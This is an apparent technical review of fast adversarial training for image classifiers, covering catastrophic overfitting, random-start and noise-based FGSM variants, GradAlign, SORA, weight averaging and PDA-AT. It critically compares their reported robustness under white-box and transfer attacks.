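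In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed model with FGSM steps of different lengths. The model, trained at 8/255, resisted steps of 6/255 but failed at 2/255 along the same direction. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the model is correct near the points where the fixed-length training step lands but wrong between the original image and those points. In *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found a matching symptom in the training loss. Without a random start, the loss was lower after the FGSM step than before it, so the attack was making the images easier to classify.

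Other researchers have centred their explanations on these easier examples. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls them abnormal adversarial examples and argues that suppressing them can prevent the collapse. Lin also attributes the collapse to shortcuts that let a network bypass real robustness, and to over-memorisation of particular training patterns. These explanations overlap considerably, because a network that has learned where FGSM places its adversarial examples has also learned a shortcut.

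### FGSM from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that a random start often prevents the collapse. Their method draws random noise $\eta$, computes the gradient at the noisy image, takes one step and clips the result:

$$\eta\sim U(-\epsilon,\epsilon)^d,\qquad \delta=\mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big)\Big)$$

$U(-\epsilon,\epsilon)^d$ means that each of the $d$ noise values is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The clip is the same projection into the cube that PGD uses. The recommended step $\alpha$ is 10/255 for a budget $\epsilon$ of 8/255, or 1.25 times $\epsilon$.

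Suppose the budget is 0.03, so $\alpha$ is 0.0375, the noise is $(0.02,\ -0.01,\ -0.028)$ and the gradient's signs are plus, minus, plus. Adding the step to the noise gives $(0.0575,\ -0.0475,\ 0.0095)$, and clipping gives $(0.03,\ -0.03,\ 0.0095)$. Plain FGSM with the same signs would give $(0.03,\ -0.03,\ 0.03)$, so the random start makes the third entry smaller but doesn't change any signs.

This holds in general because the step is longer than $\epsilon$. A number that starts at the far limit, $-\epsilon$, and moves up by $1.25\epsilon$ still ends above zero. If the gradient had the same signs at every starting point, 62.5% of the numbers would end at the limit and the rest would spread evenly between $0.25\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Two such perturbations of one image would have a cosine of about 0.94, an angle of roughly 21 degrees. Any greater variety must come from the gradient changing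 between starts.

The random start also makes training unreliable, which you can't see from a single good run. Chen and colleagues ran the method ten times on CIFAR-10 with the recommended step size. The best run kept 46.3% accuracy under PGD, but the average was 42.1% because many runs failed.

Researchers have proposed three competing explanations for why random starts work when they do. Wang, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training*, favour the explanation that random starts let a single step reach more of the perturbations that PGD would find. Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose that noise and clipping make the perturbation smaller, which suits a one-step attack. In the calculation above, the perturbation is about 11% shorter than FGSM's. Chen and colleagues argue that random starts smooth the loss. A gradient at a random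 nearby point samples the average slope around the image, and that average varies more gently than the loss itself, so a long step is less likely to overshoot. They found that, during training, the loss curved less sharply at randomly perturbed images than at the originals.

### Larger noise without clipping

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses twice as much noise and drops the clip:

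$$\eta\sim U(-2\epsilon,2\epsilon)^d,\qquad \delta=\eta+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big)$$

N-FGSM's only remaining limit is that pixel values must stay valid. If the gradient's signs are again held fixed, half the perturbation's components would exceed the budget, some reaching up to three times its size, and a quarter would move against the gradient. Two perturbations of the same image would have a cosine of only 0.43, and each would be about 53% longer than FGSM's. The small-perturbation explanation therefore can't account for N-FGSM, as Teymourian and colleagues also point out.

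N-FGSM's success has been credited to the variety of its random starts. Doubling the range of the noise makes the space of possible starts $2^{3072}$ times larger for a CIFAR-10 image. The figure is correct but overstates the gain, because most of that space is random noise, which barely changes the loss on its own. N-FGSM's perturbations differ mainly in this noise, while the gradient step, which is the harmful part, varies only as much as the gradient does.

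The following table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Three use the target's gradients, and the fourth only queries the target. Pan took the scores from a benchmark that trains every method the same way at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The ranges are standard deviations across runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 16.6 ± 0.5 | 14.9 ± 3.8 |
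| FGSM from a random start | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 21.4 ± 2.2 | 16.3 ± 0.7 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 24.9 ± 0.5 | 18.8 ± 0.1 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6 | 25.4 ± 0.1 | 17.9 ± 0.2 |
| PGD | 44.3 ± 0.1 | 21.4 ± 0.2 | 17.0 ± 0.1 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 26.9 ± 0.2 | 19.8 ± 0.2 |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero because the benchmark keeps each run's best checkpoint, which can predate the collapse. The random start improves the average on CIFAR-10 but leaves a spread of more than five points. N-FGSM removes most of that spread. It also beats plain PGD, but this is weak evidence that noise can replace attack steps. Averaging the weights during training adds six points to PGD on CIFAR-10, which is more than N-FGSM's lead over plain PGD.

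### Starts that spread the model's outputs

Random pixels tend to leave a model's output almost unchanged, so random starts can be less varied than they look. Wang and colleagues' method, DIP-FAT, chooses starts that push the output in random directions instead. It draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, collects the weights in a list $w$, and moves the image so as to raise the weighted sum of the model's class scores $f$:

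$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta+\beta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,w\cdot f(x+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\beta$ is random, between 0 and $2\alpha$. After one or two of these steps, the method takes the usual FGSM step of size $\alpha$ and clips again. For example, in a three-class problem with $w=(0.8,\ -0.5,\ 0.1)$, the start raises the score of class 1 and lowers that of class 2, whatever the correct label is. The method draws a new $w$ for each image.

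Wang and colleagues tested two versions on CIFAR-10. One begins from random noise, and the other reuses the perturbation from the previous batch.

| Starting point | Output steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 84.0% | 45.3% | 26 |
| Random noise | 1 | 87.2% | 44.1% | 41 |
| Random noise | 2 | 86.4% | 45.6% | 55 |
| Previous perturbation | 0 | 86.0% | 42.4% | 25 |
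| Previous perturbation | 1 | 85.0% | 45.3% | 40 |
| Previous perturbation | 2 | 88.1% | 45.9% | 54 |

When training starts from random noise, adding two output steps raises robustness by 0.3 percentage points and doubles the training time, while adding one lowers robustness. The gain is larger with the reused perturbation, but that version was less robust to begin with. Clean accuracy improves more than robustness does. Wang and colleagues say that DIP-FAT solves catastrophic overfitting, but they report one score per setting and not the failure rate over repeated runs needed to support that claim.

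The final FGSM step may explain the small effect on robustness. Because $\alpha$ stayed at 10/255, this step again sets the sign of every entry in the perturbation, wherever the start was. A more varied start can change the perturbation's direction only by changing the sizes of its entries or by moving to a point where the gradient has different signs.

Backward smoothing, the method of Chen and colleagues, also works back from random outputs but gets much more from them. It builds on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the largest change in the model's predicted probabilities within the cube. With $s$ for the function that turns class scores into probabilities, and $\mathrm{KL}$ for a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, the two stages are

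$$\xi=\arg\min_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(s(f(x)+\gamma\psi),\,s(f(x+\xi))\big),\qquad \delta=\arg\max_{\|\xi+\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(s(f(x)),\,s(f(x+\xi+\delta))\big)$$

Here $\psi$ is random noise added to the class scores, and $\gamma$ is its size. The method looks for a start $\xi$ that reproduces those noisy scores, then attacks from there, approximating each stage with one gradient step. On CIFAR-10 it kept 52.5% accuracy under 100-step PGD after 164 minutes of training. Ordinary two-step TRADES kept 48.8% after the same training time, and the full ten-step TRADES kept 52.7% after 482 minutes.

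A better start therefore added nearly four points with the same amount of compute. The TRADES penalty may depend on the start more than the usual loss does. The penalty and its slope are both zero at the original image, so an attack that starts there has no direction to follow. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to smoothness, having measured much less curvature at their starts than at random ones. But their starts also produce more varied outputs, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

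### GradAlign and the case for smoothness

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, offers a cleaner comparison because it tackles smoothness directly. It adds a penalty to the loss whenever the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random nearby point disagree:

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)+\lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

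With the usual $\lambda$ of 0.2, a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.02 to the loss and a cosine of 0 adds 0.2. Teymourian and colleagues describe a version that computes the training perturbation $\delta$ with ordinary FGSM from a random start.

This penalty pushes the gradient towards the same direction at every start, which makes the perturbations of an image more alike. If the gradients agreed perfectly, the perturbations' cosine would be the 0.94 calculated earlier. That should do harm if varied directions are what prevents catastrophic overfitting, yet in the benchmark GradAlign did about as well as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, slightly better on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on Tiny-ImageNet. It also did much better than the random start alone, mostly by avoiding failed runs, since it led by only 0.7 points when Chen and colleagues compared the methods at their best settings.

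Variety is also not enough by itself. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM kept only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, despite its large noise. Two other methods stayed robust but needed more computation or memory. ELLE penalises departures from a straight-line loss, while MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starts and changes only the pixel values where all three gradients have the same sign. MultiGrad uses its random starts to find agreement, much as the voting attack of Huang and colleagues does.

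These comparisons suggest that local smoothness prevents the collapse, and that noise provides some of that smoothness with little compute. They address only the collapse. When the loss is smooth, the model's own gradient reliably indicates its weaknesses, but another model's gradient may still point in a direction that the training attack never covered.

GradAlign is slow to train because its penalty contains gradients, and updating the weights requires differentiating those gradients. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training took 402 minutes with GradAlign, 82 with the random start and 430 with ten-step PGD.

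### SORA and adaptive step sizes

SORA, published in 2026, keeps the random start and adjusts the length of the step to the curvature of the loss. It computes the gradient $g$ at the noisy image and moves each number by a different random amount:

$$x'=x+\eta+a\odot\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad a\sim U(0,\alpha^*)^d,\qquad \alpha^*=\min\Big(2\epsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $v$ is the slope of the loss at the end of the step divided by the slope at its beginning, both measured along the step, with the ratio averaged over recent batches. On a straight-line loss, $v$ is 1 and SORA uses the longest step, $2\epsilon$, which is 16/255 at the usual budget. If the slope halves along the way, $v$ is 0.5 and $\alpha^*$ drops to 0.04, about 10/255. If the slope falls to zero, $\alpha^*$ drops to about 5/255. Training already computes the gradient at the perturbed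 image to update the weights, so the adjustment adds almost no computation. It uses values from earlier batches, assuming that the curvature changes slowly.

The adjustment makes little difference where the loss is already smooth. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 48.6%, compared with 48.7% for N-FGSM at the same batch size. On PathMNIST, SORA repeatedly shortened and lengthened its steps, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5%, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA scored 18.6% and N-FGSM 15.5%.

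An ablation on PathMNIST, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, shows which part did the work:

| Version of SORA | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.7% | 45.6% |
| Without random sampling | 85.7% | 45.4% |
| With the step size clamped | 86.8% | 34.1% |
| Without the adaptive step size | 89.9% | 17.2% |

These results support only the strength and size of the step, though Teymourian and colleagues read them as support for both stronger attacks and more varied directions. The loss was 28 points without the adaptation and 0.2 points without the random sampling.

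They also say SORA needs no tuning for each dataset, since they used the same settings in every test. But they chose two of those settings on PathMNIST, the dataset with the most striking result, and performance there is sensitive to them. With the maximum step fixed at $2\epsilon$, accuracy under PGD ranged from 19.9% to 45.6% across the nine combinations they tried. The advantage over N-FGSM is too large to dismiss for that reason, but its size on a new dataset is hard to predict.

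### The weight-drift explanation

Most of these remedies change the attack or the loss, but Pan looked at how the model's weights move during the collapse. He kept a running average $\bar{w}$ of the weights $w$, moving it 0.05% of the way towards $w$ after each batch. Over the same 100 batches in which the current weights lost most of their robustness, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD.

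He then measured models on the straight line between the two:

$$w(a)=\bar{w}+a\,(w-\bar{w}),\qquad 0\le a\le 1$$

Along the lines that ended in a collapsed model, robustness to PGD fell by between 69% and 77%, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. The collapsed weights were no better at the training task. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so gradient descent doesn't correct the drift.

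This fits the explanations based on the attack, since FGSM training measures the loss at only one point in each image's cube. Pan's measurements also show no barrier between the robust weights and the collapsed ones.

His remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. The underlying training method starts its attack from random noise and penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Without the reset, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a random start did not reliably prevent collapse, even with the added penalties. With the reset, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.5%. The timing of the reset matters, since in a run that began identically, a threshold of 10 points triggered it one epoch later and the model ended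 at 7.9%.

The explanation is incomplete. Pan took his detailed measurements on plain FGSM training, where the reset doesn't work because the average eventually drifts too. He attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, but his theory assumes there is no such bias. It remains largely unexplained why plain FGSM training has this bias and his own method doesn't. Four successful runs are also few, and Pan calculates that the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%.

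### More steps and more restarts

An extra attack step computes the gradient again at the point the first step reached, which FGSM never does. After catastrophic overfitting, this second gradient is nearly perpendicular to the first, so the extra step finds weaknesses that one step would miss.

The cost is easy to count. Training with $k$ attack steps needs $k$ gradient computations for the attack and one more to update the weights. Repeating the attack from $r$ random starts needs $rk+1$. One step therefore costs 2 computations per batch, two steps cost 3, ten steps cost 11, and ten steps from five starts would cost 51. Chen and colleagues' training times follow this pattern closely. The accuracies below are under 100-step PGD, with each method at its best settings:

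| Attack steps during training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from a random start | 46.3% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 82 |
| 2 | 49.9% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 127 |
| 10 | 51.1% | 28.5% | 21.3% | 430 |

On CIFAR-10, the second step adds 3.6 points for 45 extra minutes. The next eight steps together add 1.2 points for another 303 minutes. Gains level off in the same way on the other datasets. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls slightly as the number of steps increases, from 84.8% to 82.4%.

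Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from random starts around test images and found that the loss rose quickly, then levelled off after a few steps. This likely explains why extra steps add little.

They also tested whether some random starts would lead to a much higher loss than others. For each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though adversarial training lowered the whole cluster. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the cube of allowed perturbations. Along the straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. Some of the perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, so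 a method that samples only close to that gradient would miss them.

In training, therefore, a second restart usually finds a different perturbation, but not a more harmful one. Ordinary PGD training already gets much of that variety without extra computation, because each image receives a new random start every epoch. Over 100 epochs, each image has 100 chances to reach different maxima, although the weights change between them.

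Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the tight clusters that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The experiments can't rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss. But if PGD comes close to the highest loss in the cube, transfer attacks in the same cube can't raise the loss much further.

### What the experiments say about transfer

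PGD training is the only method in this group with a transfer accuracy to report. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 95% accuracy under transfer attacks and more than 89% under the strongest white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 64% and 46%. They also found that using larger networks and training on FGSM or PGD examples instead of clean images both improved resistance to transfer attacks. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the random start or varies the number of restarts during training.

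Pan's comparison of random-start FGSM, N-FGSM and GradAlign doesn't report accuracy under transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues tested DIP-FAT only with FGSM and PGD. The main experiments on backward smoothing and SORA use PGD and AutoAttack, and Chen and colleagues added RayS, an attack that uses only the target's predicted labels. RayS and the query-based part of AutoAttack are black-box attacks but not transfer attacks.

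A transferred perturbation can't do more harm than the worst one in the cube, so white-box accuracy under AutoAttack is an approximate floor for transfer accuracy. That floor is about 48% for N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, but less than 8% for one of Pan's collapsed models, which has a clean accuracy of 92.6%. Preventing catastrophic overfitting therefore matters for transfer even if the remedy adds no useful variety to the perturbations.

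The white-box score sets a floor for transfer accuracy but gives little indication of how far above it that accuracy will be. Changing the source model moved the transfer accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by nearly 22 points. The differences between N-FGSM, GradAlign and PGD under AutoAttack are far smaller, so their ranking could easily change under transfer attacks.

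## Does sampling directions around the gradient improve transfer robustness?

A training attack can vary its perturbations by starting from a random point, which changes where it computes the gradient, or by computing one gradient and sampling directions around it. *Perturbation Augmentation for Adversarial Training with Diverse Attacks* (Serbes and Baytaş, 2024) takes the second approach with a method called Perturbation Direction Augmentation for Adversarial Training (PDA-AT). On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under transfer attacks was one to three percentage points higher than that of the method it builds on. Clean accuracy seems to have risen by about as much, so the gain under attack may not reflect better robustness.

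Serbes and Baytaş argue that training on strong but similar perturbations makes a model overfit to them. In *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), Baytaş and Deb had already argued that PGD often pushes images in similar directions. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD on the same image, they found nearly perpendicular perturbations, so it isn't obvious that PGD lacks variety.

### Feature scattering

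*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) introduced feature scattering, the method that PDA-AT modifies. Most training attacks perturb each image separately and use its label to raise the loss, but feature scattering perturbs a whole batch together and ignores the labels. Ignoring them removes the usual cause of label leaking. The method changes the pixels so that the network's outputs for the perturbed batch, taken as a set, differ as much as possible from its outputs for the original batch.

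The difference between the two sets is their optimal-transport distance, the cost of the cheapest way to turn one into the other:

$$\mathcal{D}=\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,C_{ij},\qquad C_{ij}=1-\cos\big(f(x_i),\,f(x'_j)\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the network's list of class scores for original image $i$, and $f(x'_j)$ is its list for perturbed image $j$. The cost $C_{ij}$ is small when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in similar directions. $T_{ij}$ is the weight that the plan moves from $i$ to $j$. In a batch of $n$ images, the total weight moved from each original image is $1/n$, as is the total moved to each perturbed image.

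Suppose a batch holds two images, A and B. Matching each original with its own perturbed version has a transport cost of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, an average of 0.45. Matching each original with the other image's perturbed version has costs of 0.1 and 0.2, an average of 0.15. The distance is the lower average, 0.15. A perturbation that makes A look like B to the network, and B look like A, therefore produces only a small distance, even though it would fool the network on both images.

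The attack starts from random noise, takes one step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of this distance's gradient, and projects the result into the cube. The network then trains on the perturbed images with smoothed labels. Label smoothing takes part of the correct class's 100% target probability and spreads it evenly across all classes. Feature scattering and PDA-AT both use a smoothing factor of 0.5. With ten classes, the usual formula sets a target of 55% for the correct class and 5% for each of the others.

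Zhang and Wang trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and it kept 70.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Accuracy was 56.0% when they changed only the training perturbations, computing them from the labels, and 57.5% when they used no labels but matched each image only with its own perturbed version. They attribute the 70.5% result to the transport plan, which accounts for relations between images.

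### The principal direction in PDA-AT

PDA-AT keeps the single step but changes the distance. It compares the perturbed batch $X'$ with itself, using the squared distance between class scores as the cost:

$$\delta_{\text{OT}}=\arg\max\ \mathcal{D}(X',X'),\qquad C_{ij}=\big\|f(x'_i)-f(x'_j)\big\|_2^2$$

Serbes and Baytaş call the result the principal adversarial direction. They suspect that feature scattering limits variety by always pushing away from the original images. A step that spreads out the batch itself should change more from one weight update to the next.

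As the formula is written, though, the new distance is always zero. Matching an image with itself adds nothing to the distance, so the optimal plan matches every image with itself, whatever the perturbation. In practice, both methods approximate the distance with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which also gives a little weight to the other pairs. Those pairs can make the gradient nonzero, and because the attack uses only the gradient's sign, even a tiny gradient produces a full-size step. The principal direction therefore depends on the approximation, which the formula doesn't show.

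To show that the new direction is more varied, Serbes and Baytaş computed perturbations for CIFAR-10 training images at several epochs and measured each one's cosine with a single random reference direction. The cosines had a larger standard deviation for PDA-AT than for feature scattering. But pure noise would score about as high as possible on this measure, so a high score needn't mean that the extra variety is harmful to the model. The comparison also covers only the principal directions of different images, not the directions that PDA-AT then samples for each image.

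### Sampling within 45 degrees

To get new directions, PDA-AT mixes the principal direction with a random vector $\delta_\perp$ that is perpendicular to it:

$$\delta_{\text{rand}}=\cos(\alpha)\,\delta_{\text{OT}}+\sin(\alpha)\,\delta_\perp$$

The angle $\alpha$ is random, between 0 and 45 degrees. A third perturbation, $\delta_{45}$, uses the same formula with $\alpha$ fixed at 45 degrees. Serbes and Baytaş chose 45 degrees as the limit because a direction too far from the principal one might no longer harm the model. The method clips all three perturbations to the budget, clips the perturbed images to valid pixel values, and trains the network on all three images with the same label.

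Sampling needs no further attack gradients, but training on the samples takes more computation. If each epoch still covers the whole training set, each image needs four gradient computations, one for the attack and three for the weight update. Feature scattering needs two, and PGD training with three attack steps needs four. The network also trains on three times as many perturbed images, which could change the results even if the directions didn't matter.

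The clipping has a large effect at 45 degrees, where the sine and cosine are both about 0.707. Assume that every entry of both vectors is plus or minus $\epsilon$. For the two to be perpendicular, their signs must agree on exactly half of the entries. An invented input of four numbers with a budget of 0.03 shows the result:

| Vector | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
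| Principal direction | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random perpendicular vector | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mixture at 45 degrees | 0.042 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Mixture after clipping | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

Where the signs agree, the mixture exceeds the budget and clipping returns it to the principal perturbation. Where they disagree, the two cancel. Half the pixel values therefore keep the principal perturbation and half get none. If the gradient is $(0.25,\ -0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)$, the principal direction raises a linear loss by $0.03\times 1=0.03$, and the clipped mixture raises it by 0.015. The gain is always halved when the gradient's entries are equal in size. When they differ, the gain depends on which half keeps the perturbation, but it is still halved on average.

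For smaller angles, the remaining share of the gain is $(1+\cos\alpha-\sin\alpha)/2$, which is 77% at 22.5 degrees. No pixel value moves against the principal direction at any angle up to 45 degrees. Under these assumptions, sampling only weakens the principal perturbation on a random half of the pixel values, which is closer to deleting parts of one attack than to finding a second one.

In practice, the random start leaves some entries of the principal direction short of the limit, and a perpendicular vector with uneven entries would reverse the sign of the perturbation at some pixels. If $\delta_\perp$ were Gaussian noise of the same length, about 16% of the entries would change sign at 45 degrees. The published algorithm also appears to use the same perpendicular vector for both sampled copies. If so, the three perturbations lie in a single plane, and the copies are less varied than their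 number suggests.

### The ablation

Serbes and Baytaş tested combinations of these perturbations on CIFAR-10, using feature scattering's own direction as the principal one. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps, and CW-20 replaces PGD's usual loss with one based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes.

| Training perturbations | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
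|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal and one random direction | 92.98% | 92.54% | 62.83% | 58.60% |
| Principal and two random directions | 92.44% | 89.27% | 59.74% | 57.40% |
| Principal, one random direction and the 45-degree one | 93.68% | 94.33% | 68.08% | 61.88% |

Adding a second random direction lowered PGD-20 accuracy by 3.1 points, so more directions don't always help. Replacing that direction with the 45-degree one raised accuracy by 8.3 points. A wider angle may help, since a random angle averages only 22.5 degrees. But Serbes and Baytaş report a single score for each combination, so differences between training runs might account for part of the pattern.

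The table has no row for the principal direction alone, which is needed to show whether sampling helps. The nearest substitute is Zhang and Wang's published result for ordinary feature scattering, 70.5% under PGD-20 and 62.4% under CW-20. Both figures are higher than any in the table. The ablation gives no evidence that sampling helps against multi-step attacks, but the training runs differ, so this comparison doesn't prove that sampling did harm.

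### The transfer results

For the transfer test, Serbes and Baytaş computed perturbations on two CIFAR-10 source models, one with ordinary training and one with seven-step PGD training. They retrained feature scattering from its published code as the baseline. The table gives transfer accuracy:

| Attack on the source | Feature scattering, ordinary source | PDA-AT, ordinary source | Feature scattering, PGD-trained source | PDA-AT, PGD-trained source |
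|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 89.42% | 91.94% | 76.60% | 78.40% |
| PGD-100 | 89.33% | 92.14% | 76.46% | 77.94% |
| CW-20 | 89.41% | 91.87% | 77.71% | 78.86% |
| CW-100 | 89.34% | 91.88% | 77.44% | 78.76% |

PDA-AT is ahead in every row, by 2.5 to 2.8 points with the ordinary source and by 1.2 to 1.8 points with the PGD-trained one. The lead is smaller with the PGD-trained source, which is the harder test. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found in experiments on a large collection of models that perturbations transfer best when both the source and the target have had adversarial training.

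PDA-AT also had higher clean accuracy, at 92.83% compared with 90.0% for the published feature-scattering model. That 2.83-point difference is slightly larger than PDA-AT's lead under attacks from the ordinary source. If the retrained baseline also had a clean accuracy of 90.0%, PGD-20 from the ordinary source lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for feature scattering and 0.9 for PDA-AT. From the PGD-trained source, it lowered accuracy by 13.4 and 14.4 points, respectively. In that case, PDA-AT lost slightly more accuracy to transfer attacks than the baseline did, and its lead came entirely from its higher clean accuracy.

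However, the results omit the retrained baseline's clean accuracy, and the verdict depends on it. If that accuracy is above about 91%, PDA-AT would lose less accuracy than feature scattering under PGD-20 from either source. A model that makes fewer errors under attack is more useful whatever the reason, so a user might not care whether the advantage comes from higher clean accuracy or a smaller loss under attack. But the distinction matters for judging whether varied directions protect a model from transferred perturbations.

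Even a real gain in transfer robustness couldn't be attributed to sampling, because PDA-AT changes both the distance and the number of directions, and the transfer test doesn't include a model that changes only the distance. The clean accuracy test does include one, which reached 90.24%, so nearly all of the rise to 92.83% came with the sampled copies.

### Warning signs in the white-box results

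The white-box results on CIFAR-10 do separate the two changes. The first row below is from Zhang and Wang.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-10 | CW-20 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 78.4% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 62.6% | 62.4% | 60.6% |
| PDA-AT, principal direction only | 90.2% | 78.1% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 71.1% | 62.1% | 59.7% | 57.5% |
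| PDA-AT with sampling | 92.8% | 91.5% | 74.2% | 71.8% | 66.7% | 64.4% | 60.6% | 53.9% |

Sampling raised accuracy by 13 points under FGSM but lowered it by more than 4 points under PGD-100 and nearly 4 under CW-100. This left PDA-AT almost 7 points below feature scattering under CW-100. Higher accuracy under weak attacks and lower accuracy under strong ones is a typical result of gradient masking.

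PDA-AT's accuracy also keeps falling as the attack gets longer, with no sign of levelling off by step 100. From 10 to 100 steps, it lost 7.4 points under PGD and 10.5 under CW. In Zhang and Wang's tests, a PGD-trained network lost 0.3 and 0.5 points over the same range.

In two of the results, FGSM accuracy is higher than clean accuracy, which can happen in catastrophic overfitting. The best combination in the ablation scored 94.33% under FGSM and 93.68% on clean images. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the full method scored 97.33% under FGSM and 97.15% on clean images. The main CIFAR-10 model's FGSM accuracy is lower than its clean accuracy, but only by 1.3 points.

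Serbes and Baytaş conclude that PDA-AT doesn't mask its gradients, because it is more accurate under transfer attacks than under white-box ones. This comparison can't rule out masking, because masking may weaken a white-box attack and still leave it stronger than a transfer attack. Feature scattering passed the same check in 2019, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 36.64%, according to *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Serbes and Baytaş report no AutoAttack result for PDA-AT.

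Feature-scattering models may produce weak perturbations, as the masked ImageNet network of Tramèr and colleagues did. Zhang and Wang attacked their feature-scattering network with perturbations from a second network trained in the same way, and it kept 81.6% accuracy under PGD-20. Serbes and Baytaş used a PGD-trained network as the source instead, and feature scattering fell to 76.6%. One would expect the network trained in the same way to be the stronger source, though the two figures come from different training runs. There is no published test of PDA-AT against perturbations from a second PDA-AT network.

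Label smoothing may explain part of PDA-AT's white-box scores. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with a smoothing factor of 0.9 and no adversarial examples. It kept about 75% accuracy under 20-step PGD, more than their PGD-trained network did. Perturbations transferred from an ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 8.15%, and a white-box attack with more varied starting points reduced it to 0.15%. Smoothing keeps the class scores within a narrow range and seems to misdirect ordinary PGD. The effect became marked at factors above 0.3, so PDA-AT's factor of 0.5 is high enough to matter.

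A control from Zhang and Wang supports this. They trained a network on random noise and kept all their other settings the same. It had 29.9% accuracy under PGD-20 and 18.3% under PGD-100, while an ordinary network scored zero. But label smoothing can't account for the transfer results, because the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' network fell sharply under perturbations from an ordinary source, while PDA-AT kept about 92% accuracy against them.

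### Random directions in 3,072 dimensions

Geometry also gives a reason to doubt that sampling helps against attacks from other models. A transfer attacker's perturbation points in a fixed direction that the defender doesn't know. Sampling covers that direction better only if the samples are closer to it than the principal direction is. The calculation below is simple arithmetic on idealised vectors, not a published finding about PDA-AT.

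Suppose that the source model's perturbation has a cosine of 0.20 with the principal direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perpendicular vector has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3072}=0.018$ in size with any fixed direction, and it's as likely to be negative as positive. A sample at 45 degrees then has this cosine with the source's direction:

$$0.707\times 0.20\ \pm\ 0.707\times 0.018\ \approx\ 0.14\pm 0.01$$

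The sample loses 29% of its alignment with the source, and the perpendicular vector restores almost none of it. The sample's angle to the source's direction is about 82 degrees, compared with 78 for the principal direction. The sample would be better aligned than the principal direction only if the perpendicular vector had a cosine of at least 0.083 with the source's direction. That is more than four times the typical size, and only about one random vector in a million would reach it.

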